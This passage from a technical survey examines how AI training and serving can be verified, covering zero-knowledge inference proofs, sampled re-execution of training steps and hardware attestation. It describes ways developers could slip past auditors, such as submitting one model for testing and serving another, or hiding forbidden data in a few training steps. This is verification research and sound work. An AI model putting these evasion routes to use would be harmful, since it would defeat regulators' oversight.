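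The figure of 110 tokens per second counts all the tokens that the prover runs through the model. By default, according to Solberg, a proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only that the next token is the one the model ranks highest. In this mode, FlashProve checks one new token about every nine seconds. It can also check every token of a reply, and Ticong writes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this made no measurable difference to the speed. But the rule for accepting tokens is then looser, so tokens other than the model's first choice can pass.

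Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) summarises the limits of FlashProve that Anthropic lists in its technical report. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It uses integer arithmetic and deterministic decoding, so the same prompt always gets the same reply, whereas chat services usually pick at random among the likely next tokens. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and someone who measures how long a proof takes to generate might learn something about the weights.

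Anthropic and its collaborators proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. A slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one written in C++ agreed on every test proof. The prover has not been formally checked. A mistake in it could leak the weights, but it could not get a false claim past a correct verifier.

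### How VerInf, Attestable and Sable compare

Infobae also cites Anthropic's figures for VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would take about 9 seconds, making it more than 5,000 times as fast. The comparison is Anthropic's own, and different hardware may explain part of the gap.

Attestable, a start-up, says that it can prove 53 tokens per second for one sequence of 16,000 tokens and 77 for four sequences of 4,000 each. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company also claims that its proofs take up about 5 to 8 megabytes and that checking one takes between 157 and 648 milliseconds. If these figures are right, Attestable handles contexts 16 times as long as FlashProve's and verifies proofs much faster. But Attestable itself calls them "alpha results", and it used a different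 model from FlashProve's. Outsiders can't reproduce the results because the company has not published its code.

Solberg has published the code for Sable, which proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens, and it checks random decoding by fixing the random numbers in advance. This suggests that FlashProve's limits on context length and decoding could be lifted. However, Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

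### The integer model and the model on the server

As with proofs of training, the proof covers an integer version of the model, but providers normally serve a floating-point version. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick and the 16-bit version chose different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

Even small percentages of disagreement add up over a reply. If the versions disagree at 6.8% of positions, and each disagreement is independent of the others, they have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing on all 100 tokens of a short reply. Ticong reports that Anthropic compared 192 stored floating-point replies with the integer model's first choices, and none matched at every position. An honest provider that serves the floating-point model would therefore usually fail an exact check. Song adds that these failures can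 leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on secret values inside the model.

The simplest remedy is to serve the integer model. Solberg wrote a program that does this for the 32-billion-weight model. It was slightly faster than an 8-bit floating-point version when handling one conversation at a time, but ran at 79% of that version's speed when generating text for 32 conversations at once. The integer versions of two related models scored 1.4 and 1.6 points lower on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. A provider might accept these losses for a service where customers need proof, but probably not for all its traffic.

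Song would instead keep the floating-point model and check a random sample of its operations, allowing for rounding errors. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation without failing the check. Lowering this limit to a tenth of the computation would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a developer proves that its committed model gets a certain score. Can the verifier conclude anything about how the developer trained it?

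Suppose two developers each fine-tune a copy of the same open model on biomedical text, and both models reach a loss of 0.99 on unseen biomedical text. *zkLLMPoT* cites published results in which such training lowered this loss from 1.32 to 0.99, which means the model gave the correct next token about 39% more probability on (geometric) average. One developer used only textbooks, and we call its model Clean. The other also used papers from the biosecurity agency's list in claim B, and we call its model Tainted.

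Both developers commit to their weights, receive the auditor's sequences and prove a loss of 0.99. Both proofs are valid, and the auditor can't tell from them which model is which, even though Claim B is true only for Clean. Better cryptography would not help, because the score depends only on the weights and the test, and very different training histories can lead to the same score.

A more specific test, such as measuring the loss on one of the forbidden papers, might still provide some evidence, since a model often has an unusually low loss on text it has memorised. If Tainted had a loss of 0.4 on the paper and Clean had 1.5, the auditor would have good reason to investigate. But Clean could also have a low loss if permitted textbooks quote the paper at length. Tainted's developer could avoid a low loss by training on paraphrases, or by later training the model to do badly on the original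 wording.

Committing before the challenge is less useful here. To keep the listed papers out of training, a developer has to know the list beforehand, so it also knows which papers the auditor might test. Committing first helps more when a publisher is investigating a possible copyright violation, because the publisher can choose its test passages after the developer has committed.

Outcome tests provide even less evidence about claim A, because two developers may reach the same score even if one trains on 20 trillion tokens and the other on half as many, better-chosen ones. The size of the committed model is not reliable evidence of computation either. Song cites work on "hollow" models, in which a provider fills much of a large network with zeros or regular patterns, so that running it takes much less computation than its size suggests.

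*zkLLMPoT* itself warns against reading its certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

### One commitment for the tested model and the served model

These proofs are much more useful for claim C, that the model now served to users is the one the declared run produced. An outside evaluator normally can't confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets. A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and serve a more capable one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists lying about a deployed model's identity among the threats regulators face.

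A commitment can close this gap. The developer commits to the weights, and the evaluator tests the model and records the commitment alongside the results. A user who receives an answer with a valid proof against the same commitment knows that the answer came from the tested weights. If the developer fine-tunes the model, even slightly, the changed model needs a new commitment, and the old test results no longer apply. Infobae says Anthropic also sees a use for regulators who want to allow only approved models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements".

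The test and the answers need to use the same kind of commitment. zkLLMPoT and FlashProve commit to weights in different ways, so the two fingerprints can't simply be compared. It would be easier to use FlashProve for the test as well, since a test is just a set of prompts and answers. A multiple-choice question needs only one token as an answer, which suits FlashProve's default mode. Proving 1,000 such answers, with 1,024 tokens of context each, would take about 2.6 hours on one H100. The proofs would take up 19 gigabytes, and a verifier that checked 24 at a time could finish in about a quarter of an hour. (Evaluators could also run the test inside trusted hardware.)

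Proving every answer would be far too expensive, but a provider could prove a random 1%. If a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the prompt, this would add 72% to 94% to the cost of processing prompts. The provider must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove, or it could use the approved model only for those. The sample should also come from answers that users received, because the provider could otherwise keep a separate set of answers for the verifier.

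Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that FlashProve generates the proof after the reply, so a user may act on a false answer before anyone discovers the problem. Each commitment also covers only about 16 million proven requests. The provider then has to make a new one, and the verifier needs evidence that the old and new commitments contain the same weights.

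The same weights can also behave differently under different instructions. Commercial chat services often add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and some models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Song notes that FlashProve covers neither. A provider could pass the test with one set of hidden instructions and serve users with another, so the evaluator would need to fix the instructions as well as the weights.

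A provider can also run other models on machines where nobody asks for proofs. This matters most between states. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing how AI models are used and considers none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Even if the provider cooperates, the commitment establishes only half of claim C. It links the served model to the tested one, but the verifier still needs evidence from training to show that the declared run produced those weights.

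## Checking a random sample of training steps

Repeating parts of the training run gives the most direct evidence of how the developer produced the weights. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training. The verifier later picks some of these intervals at random, someone repeats the training within them, and the verifier compares the results with the saved weights. This takes far less computation than proving every step. However, whoever repeats the training needs the data and the weights, and a random sample can easily miss a small change.

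### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed this method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for disputes over stolen models. If two companies claim the same weights, only the one that trained them should have a record of the training. The record contains the initial weights, the settings, the order of the training data, and checkpoints (weights saved during training). Apart from keeping this record, the developer trains as usual.

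To test the record, the verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next one, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones. Repeating the same steps rarely gives exactly the same weights, so the verifier accepts small differences. It can choose how many segments (the stretches between checkpoints) to repeat, based on how much computation is available and how much confidence it needs. It has to see the data and weights for every segment it checks, and Jia and colleagues assume that the verifier is honest.

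They also argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model, but later researchers found ways to get false records past the original checks.

Even if the argument had held up, it would not have been enough for a regulator. A thief forges a training record to avoid paying for training, but a developer that has broken a rule has already paid for one run and might be willing to pay for a second to hide the first. Unlike the thief, the developer also has the true record to work from.

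### Tying the record to the actual run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the method to enforce rules on large training runs and added several conditions. Software built into each AI chip would store a hash of the weights in the chip's memory at occasional random moments. The developer would later have to produce a training record that explains each stored hash. The developer would also commit to its data and settings before the run, when it can't yet know what weights the run will produce. It would generate the initial weights from a short seed with a public random number generator, so that the verifier can confirm that training started from scratch.

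Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, go further and compute the seed from the data itself. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining strings, as before,

```
seed = H( H(d1) ‖ H(d2) ‖ ... ‖ H(dn) ‖ r )
```

where r is a 32-bit number that the developer can vary to run more than one experiment. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the documents. Changing a single comma in a single document therefore gives different initial weights and a completely different order. A developer that trained on one dataset would find it very hard to come up with a second one that fits the same checkpoints.

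Repeating a segment takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues also designed a test that takes less and can be run on every segment. A language model predicts text it was just trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The verifier takes 1% of the documents in each segment and checks that the advantage appears at the checkpoint right after it. These tests together take about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The researchers tried them on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and found the same effect in published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion weights.

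The test can show that a model was trained on the declared documents, but it can't rule out that other data was used too. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added data to one of 18 segments, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of computer code. The test detected neither addition, but the weights had moved unusually far during that segment, and repeating it exposed the extra data. Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and can't yet detect copyright violations, so it would be little help to a publisher who wants to check claim B.

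The two designs also differ in what the verifier sees. Choi and colleagues give the verifier the data, code and weights, and trust it to keep them safe. In Shavit's design, the verifier receives only hashes. The developer loads the real files onto a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats the chosen segments, and the verifier learns whether the files matched the hashes and whether the check succeeded. But the cluster must be able to reproduce parts of the original run, which is difficult if the developer uses rare or proprietary hardware. Two rival states would also have to agree on chips that neither suspects of containing a back door.

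### How much a random sample catches

Suppose a fraction f of the segments in the record is false, and the verifier checks k segments that it picks at random after the developer has committed to the record. Each check misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of segments falsified | Chance that 300 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
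|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the training run, as long as the run has many more segments than the verifier checks. For example, 300 checks work about as well for a run with a million segments as for one with ten thousand.

This helps in checking claim A. To exceed the limit of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer in the example would have to train on about 5 trillion undeclared tokens. If it spread them evenly over the run, every segment would contain undeclared training and a single check could expose it. If it concentrated them in a few segments, random checks might miss those segments, but the weights would probably move far enough in them to be noticed.

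Claim B is much harder to check. Suppose the biosecurity agency's list contains 1,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. If the run took a million steps, each step processed 15.6 million tokens, so all the papers would fit into one step. Checking 300 random steps would have a 0.03% chance of finding that step. A developer that thought one pass over the papers was too little could spread repeated copies over 100 steps, or 0.01% of the run, and would still avoid detection 97% of the time. More checks don't solve this problem, because the verifier would have to check 950,000 steps for a 95% chance of finding one particular step.

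The punishment determines whether a small risk of detection deters anyone. A company that would lose its licence might not accept a 3% risk, but a state that expects a military advantage from the forbidden papers probably would.

The verifier and the developer also have to decide how often to save the weights. At 810 gigabytes per copy, saving them every 10 steps in a run of a million steps would require 81 petabytes of storage, and repeating 300 segments would take 0.3% as much computation as the training. Saving them every 1,000 steps would require only 810 terabytes, but repeating 300 segments would take 30% as much computation. Actual storage needs are larger because most training methods keep running averages for each weight, which the verifier also needs.

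### Why two honest runs differ

Two honest runs can end with different weights because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. The order can vary even on a single GPU, since its parallel calculations wait varying lengths of time for data. Software settings can enforce a fixed order on one type of GPU, but not across different types. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, reports that three types of Nvidia GPU produced different weights from the same software and random seed, even with these settings on.

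A verifier that tolerates differences between honest runs also leaves room for dishonest changes. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't detect small direct changes to the weights, which someone could use to insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). If two honest runs matched bit for bit, the verifier could compare hashes and reject any difference.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh achieve this by computing in 64-bit precision and rounding to 32 bits after each intermediate calculation. Rounding removes most of the differences, but results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary still round to different values. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers. If the developer's GPU gets 6.4999 and the auditor's gets 6.5001, one rounds to 6 and the other to 7. To prevent this, the developer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. The developer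 does not record a direction for results very close to a whole number, because copying it could create a mismatch. For example, the developer's 7.0001 and the auditor's 6.9999 both round to 7, but an auditor that copied "down" would get 6. With this method, the three types of GPU produced identical weights for GPT-2 and for an image classifier with 23 million weights.

In their scheme, the auditor repeats the whole run instead of a sample. They call it "optimistic" because nobody checks anything unless a customer becomes suspicious. The developer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree over their checkpoints. If the roots match, the developer trained the model as agreed. If not, they compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge who doubts the auditor needs to repeat only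 the steps between the previous checkpoint and that one.

An auditor who repeats every training step will catch any false one, so the scheme would work even for the 1,000 papers, provided that the auditor gets the declared dataset. But the auditor has to see everything and use as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues point out that a government using this method routinely would have to spend as much on computation as all AI developers combined.

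Determinism slows training less if the verifier can use the same type of GPU as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown from deterministic software for a language model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. It was 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Most of it came from the backward pass through attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Very large runs split individual matrices among the GPUs in a server, which must add up their partial results. The existing deterministic settings for this addition reduce communication speed by 64% or 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom software could avoid most of this slowdown.

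### A 2026 design that proves the sampled steps

The same preprint combines random sampling with zero-knowledge proofs, so that the data and weights never have to leave the developer's machines. The procedure has six parts:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a complete description of a training step. It can add promises, such as a maximum number of FLOP. The verifier commits to a secret random seed that will later determine which steps it checks.
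2. The developer performs one training step on documents that the verifier picks at random from the committed dataset, and proves that it followed the description.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain, each link of which depends on the one before.
4. A device under the verifier's control records hashes of the traffic between the servers.
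5. At the end, the verifier signs the last link of the chain and only then reveals its seed. The developer now learns which parts it has to prove, but can no longer change the record.
6. The developer repeats those parts on its own GPUs and proves that the results are correct and match the published hashes. If the results crossed the network, they must also match the verifier's record of the traffic.

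Without the device on the network, all the evidence would come from the developer, which could publish hashes for a computation unrelated to the real run. Traffic is harder to fake because the servers have to exchange results at every training step. A network card with signed software could do the same job without a new device, but a well-equipped state might be able to tamper with it.

The proofs cover the floating-point numbers that the GPUs computed, so the developer doesn't have to train a fixed-point model. The equations split each number into its sign, exponent and digits and reproduce the chip's rounding, following the order of operations fixed by the deterministic software. One multiplication and addition together take about 90 equations. Methods such as sumcheck don't work directly because they rely on exact arithmetic, so the verifier also samples the results within each step. One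 matrix product in the example model can have 33.6 million results, of which the developer proves 4,605. The verifier will almost certainly miss an error that affects only three results, but if 1% of them are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about one in 10^20.

The design suits claim A well because extra computation leaves several traces. A larger model has weight matrices of a different shape, and additional steps cause additional traffic. If the developer trains on 5 trillion tokens beyond the declared 15.6 trillion, about 24% of the inputs will be missing from the committed dataset, and 17 random checks will have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

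For claim B, the developer could promise that a public classifier flags no more than a stated share of the data, and then test this promise on a random sample of the committed documents. But if 1,000 forbidden papers are hidden among 15.6 billion documents, a sample of 10,000 has only a 0.06% chance of including any of them.

For claim C, the design provides evidence from training, which proofs about the finished model can't. The chain of hashes connects the initial weights to the final ones, but the developer proves only the sampled links. The verifier would still have to check that the last hash matches the commitment to the served model.

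### How strong the case for feasibility is

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months. Nobody has tested either estimate. For comparison, they expect special verification chips to take six to ten years to become available.

The overhead estimate includes about $326,000 for proofs, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. For a run of 100,000 steps, this pays for 10,000 proofs of single operations, 600 proofs of one to six layers, and 10 proofs of complete steps. Proving a complete step takes 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs about $14,000. If 1% of the steps are false, 10 random steps have a just under 10% chance of including a false one. The smaller proofs raise the chance of catching a false step, but not by much if the developer falsified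 only one operation in each false step.

The paper's security analysis assumes 1,000 checked steps, which leaves about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing every false step. Proving that many complete steps would cost $14 million, or 14% of the budget. A verifier that only wants to check a compute limit needs fewer proofs, but one that wants to rule out other kinds of cheating can't have both the low price and the strong guarantee.

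The paper's title says that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training "is possible". Earlier assessments were much more pessimistic, including the estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 5 × 10^5. The argument for the more optimistic view has six premises:

1. **A random sample can replace a proof of the whole run.** This follows from the sampling formula if the developer commits first, but only for deviations that affect many steps. The paper itself says that one carefully chosen bad step would probably escape.
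2. **Large runs can be made exactly repeatable at a cost of a few percent.** The measurements support this for 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. They don't cover thousands of GPUs or models whose matrices are split among several GPUs.
3. **GPUs can hash intermediate results during training with little delay.** The researchers measured an overhead of 1.6% to 3.3% with their current program. Their total assumes 0.5% to 1.5%, which they hope to reach with a better one.
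4. **A device can match network traffic to the published hashes.** Nobody has shown this yet. The device would have to process at least 400 gigabits per second, and Nvidia's communication software doesn't guarantee a fixed format for the data it sends.
5. **Proofs of floating-point arithmetic are cheap enough.** This rests on estimates of about 90 equations per multiplication and addition, and a million equations per second on each GPU. The researchers say that the first figure could be anywhere from 50 to 150 and that the second may be optimistic.
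6. **The same method works for the backward pass.** Kaizen and zkDL have proved backward passes, but in fixed point. Nobody has done so in native floating point for a complete language model, even one with a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this the riskiest part of the plan and say that a failure could force them to redesign the protocol.

If all six premises hold, the conclusion follows for large deviations in the kind of training the design covers. So far, the measurements support only parts of the second and third premises, so the title overstates the paper's results. The argument is still useful because each missing piece is specific enough to build and test.

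### Training that the design leaves out

The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, but many leading models, such as Kimi K2, are mixtures of experts. In those models, the weights used for each token are selected during the run, so the developer would also have to commit to these selections and prove that they are correct.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, is also missing. The model produces much of its own training data, so the developer can't commit to all of it beforehand. Choi and colleagues' method has the same gap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, because a fixed rule can determine whether an answer is correct. For tasks where a second model judges the answers, the developer would also have to verify how it trained that model.

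The network device also can't monitor traffic between GPUs in the same server, and the design doesn't yet work for training spread over several data centres.

Checking old steps is difficult even for a dense model in one data centre. The planned 81 terabytes of storage hold the weights for only the last 100 steps. To prove an earlier step, the developer would have to keep far more data or retrain from an older checkpoint and get exactly the same result.

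GPUs also occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error, and the researchers expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. An honest developer could therefore fail a check, and a dishonest one could blame a failed check on the hardware. The researchers have not yet found a reliable way to distinguish hardware errors from cheating.

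## Hardware attestation in trusted execution environments

The trusted-hardware approach relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the processor. In 2026 tests on a server with eight GPUs, this protection made training steps 11% to 24% longer, a small overhead compared with that of a zero-knowledge proof. But the verifier has to trust the chip and its maker. Someone also has to read the software, because a chip can identify a program but can't establish that it does what its author says.

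### How a chip identifies its software

Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so developers can run ordinary machine-learning software inside it. Each time one of these confidential virtual machines starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the machine keeps in memory. The operator controls the rest of the hardware but can read that memory only in encrypted form.

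Isolation protects secrets but proves nothing to an outsider. For that, the chip has to produce an attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. The operator starts the virtual machine. The chip hashes the first layer of software as it loads, and each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. These hashes, called measurements, cover everything from the firmware to the application.
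2. The virtual machine generates a new pair of keys, one private and one public. It puts the public key into a report, along with a random number that the verifier has just sent.
3. The chip adds the measurements and signs the report. Its signing key comes from a secret that the maker burned into the chip, and the maker publishes a certificate for that key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate. It checks the random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report, and compares each measurement with the value it has approved.
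5. If everything matches, the verifier can encrypt confidential data with the public key from the report. Only the software it has just identified can decrypt them.

If the operator adds a single line to the training program, its measurement changes and step 4 fails.

Training a language model also requires GPUs, which the CPU's protection doesn't automatically cover. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists two solutions: the AI chip can have its own protection, or engineers can build a bridge to it from the protected part of the CPU. Nvidia's H100 has its own protection. It measures its firmware and settings and signs a report separate from the CPU's. The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a session key and encrypt the traffic between them. A verifier therefore checks two signatures, one traceable to Intel or AMD and the other to Nvidia. If the operator attaches an ordinary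 GPU, the GPU's report is missing.

### What an approved hash leaves open

If the chip signs a report containing the hash of an approved training program, the verifier knows that this program was loaded but not which data it used, since the same program can train on any dataset.

To show that it processed particular inputs, the program itself has to hash its input and output files and put the hashes into the report. The chip signs the hashes without checking them. A program that copied finished weights from a disk and reported the hash of a dataset it never opened would therefore get a genuine signature, just as a program that trained a model and hashed the files it used would.

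The verifier can distinguish the two only if someone has read the code behind each measurement and confirmed that it does what its author says. That person also has to examine the rest of the virtual machine. Trask and colleagues give the example of a virtual machine that accepts remote logins, which would let an administrator change the program after the chip has signed the report. The verifier would still hold a correct measurement of the old program.

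Hardware attestation by itself shows only that certain software was loaded, so any conclusion about the data or results depends on what that software does.

### How PAL\*M records a training run

Laminator (2024) applied this method to training. It ran small classifiers inside an SGX enclave (Intel's name for the protected area), where the software hashed the data, the model and the training settings. Everything had to stay inside the enclave, which ruled out GPUs and very large datasets. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to language models, using a TDX virtual machine and an H100 GPU.

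For a training run, the PAL\*M software hashes the model architecture, dataset, training settings, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and finished weights. It puts these hashes into the report with the GPU's attestation. The processor adds the measurement of the virtual machine, which includes the training program. The report then passes through software that the operator controls to reach Intel's signing software, which is a separate protected program. The processor therefore attaches a code that only it can compute, and the signing software checks this code before signing.

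The result contains the same kind of statement as a proof of training, and the verifier sees only hashes. PAL\*M produces similar reports for fine-tuning, tests and individual answers, and a verifier can link them through the hashes they share. For claim C, the hash of the weights in a user's report would have to match the one from the training run. For claim B, the developer could run another approved program that searches the dataset for the listed documents and outputs only yes or no. A matching dataset hash would show that the program searched the data used in training.

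Attestation reports cover the floating-point weights that the GPU computed, so the developer doesn't need a separate integer version. But the developer has to set up attestation before training starts, because a chip can't attest to a run that took place outside the protected area.

### Why the dataset needs a hash that ignores order

A large dataset doesn't fit into protected memory, so it stays on a disk that the operator controls, and the program reads records from it during training. PAL\*M hashes each record when the program reads it, because if it hashed the whole dataset only at the start, the operator could change a record between the hashing and the training.

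PAL\*M uses a multiset hash because training usually reads records in random order. The hash turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers modulo a large prime, so the order of the records doesn't affect the result. With an ordinary running hash, the order d1, d2, d3 would give a different result from d3, d1, d2, and the verifier couldn't compare either with the expected hash of the dataset.

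Take three records and the prime 101. The program joins each record to its position in the dataset before hashing it. Suppose this gives

```
h(d1 ‖ 1) = 5      h(d2 ‖ 2) = 7      h(d3 ‖ 3) = 11

read in the order 1, 2, 3:   5·7·11 = 385, which is 82 modulo 101
read in the order 3, 1, 2:   11·5·7 = 385, which is 82 modulo 101
```

Suppose the operator swaps two records, so the program receives d3 as record 2 and d2 as record 3. If the hash did not include positions, the three factors would be the same as before and nobody would notice. Such swaps could let the operator control the order of training and perhaps influence the model. With positions included, the program computes two new values, say h(d3 ‖ 2) = 17 and h(d2 ‖ 3) = 13. The product is 5·17·13 = 1,105, or 95 modulo 101, which doesn't match. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, so accidental matches are not a concern.

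This works only if the program reads every record exactly once. If a run uses just part of the dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which requires checking a path through the tree for each record. If the verifier has only an ordinary hash of the dataset, such as one the developer published earlier, PAL\*M can attest that the ordinary hash and the multiset hash came from the same data.

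### What PAL\*M costs and where it has been tested

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. Their baseline is the same TDX machine without PAL\*M, so this figure includes the additional hashing and attestation but not the overhead of TDX or the encrypted link to the GPU. They also divide the added time by the total time with PAL\*M, which gives a lower percentage than dividing by the baseline time. Even so, two of their results are slightly above 11%. The table uses their measured times to show how much longer each operation took than the baseline. For operations that used a dataset, the times are for a dataset stored on disk.

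| Operation | Model size | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 124 million weights | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 3.8 to 8 billion | 1.4% to 2.1% |
| Quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) | 8 billion | 5.1% |
| Running the MMLU test | 3.8 to 8 billion | 8.3% to 12.6% |
| A chat session | 3.8 to 8 billion | 3.9% to 12.8% |
| A single answer | 3.8 to 8 billion | 84% to 198% |
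| Preprocessing or summarising a dataset | no model | 60% to 74% |

A single answer is slow because the software first has to hash all the weights, which takes the same time whether the model then answers one question or fifty. Dataset operations are slow because hashing each record takes about 2.4 milliseconds, a large addition when the program otherwise only counts the record's words.

The only model trained from scratch was GPT-2, on one GPU. Hashing should add proportionally less time for larger models. In the example run, a 405-billion-weight model would take about 5 seconds of GPU time to process a record of 1,024 tokens, so 2.4 milliseconds of hashing would add about 0.05%. Coordinating thousands of machines is harder. Each machine could hash its share of the data, and multiplying those hashes would give the hash of the whole dataset. But Chantasantitam and colleagues leave open how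 to verify such a run, particularly if some of the machines are compromised.

They also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. In this model, an attacker who controls the network, the disk and the operator's software can't learn the signing keys, forge a report or pass off a false result as the output of the stated operation. They modelled four cases, with data in memory or on disk and with public or secret outputs. The Tamarin model assumes that records are read in numerical order, and a separate proof by hand covers any order.

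None of this verifies the Python code that does the hashing. The model treats training as an abstract function that always gives the right output, and the CPU and GPU as a single trusted unit.

The threat model leaves out denial of service, side channels (leaks through timing or power use) and physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping GPUs. This may be reasonable for a cloud customer concerned about a hacker in the provider's software. A regulator has more reason to worry, because the developer it wants to check may own the machines and have months of unsupervised access to them.

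### The cost of confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measures much of the cost that PAL\*M's baseline leaves out. Asad and Grunseid (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They tested training as well as serving, with two in-house models:

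| Training run | Step time without protection | With protection | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The calculations inside each GPU were as fast as before. The delay came entirely from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

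The slowdown can be much smaller for serving. With the right settings and some software changes, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1% to 3%, compared with 30% to 40% with standard software. Each instruction from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and standard software sends many small instructions and then waits for replies. Grouping the instructions and moving the waiting to the background removed most of the loss. A developer who briefly tests confidential mode with unmodified software could easily conclude that it's impractical.

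A slowdown of 11% to 13% would lengthen the example run from 54 days to 60 or 61. But that run uses 16,384 GPUs in 2,048 eight-GPU servers, and Asad and Grunseid tested only one server. GPUs in different servers normally send data to each other directly over the network. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data have to be encrypted and sent through both servers' CPUs. In the tests, the encrypted connection between CPU and GPU carried 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without encryption. A run that depends on fast connections between servers could therefore slow down by far more than 13%. A new hardware standard, TDISP, should eventually make the route through the CPUs unnecessary, but the tested system didn't support it yet.

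Asad and Grunseid also didn't measure how long attestation and start-up take. They didn't test whether the protection works either, only what it costs.

### A secret test and a secret model in one enclave

Enclaves have got furthest in testing finished models, because an enclave can hold both the evaluator's secret questions and the developer's secret weights.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for auditing a model inside an enclave. The enclave starts from a public software image and attests to a new public key. The developer and the auditor each verify the attestation. The developer then encrypts its model using that key, and the auditor does the same with its test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result and a signed statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the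 questions. The statement goes into a public log. Later, a second enclave can serve the model to users. It loads the weights only if their hash matches the one in the log, so each user can check that an answer came from the tested model.

The prototype was slow because it ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this ratio matches their price for a CPU without an enclave. Their enclave prices, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12 on the GPU, give a factor of about 48. They expected a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times. The Blackwell measurements suggest it could be lower still.

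Compression also affects the score. The 4-bit model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version, although differences in context size may explain part of the gap. The enclave can attest that it compressed a particular full model, but the score still applies only to the compressed version.

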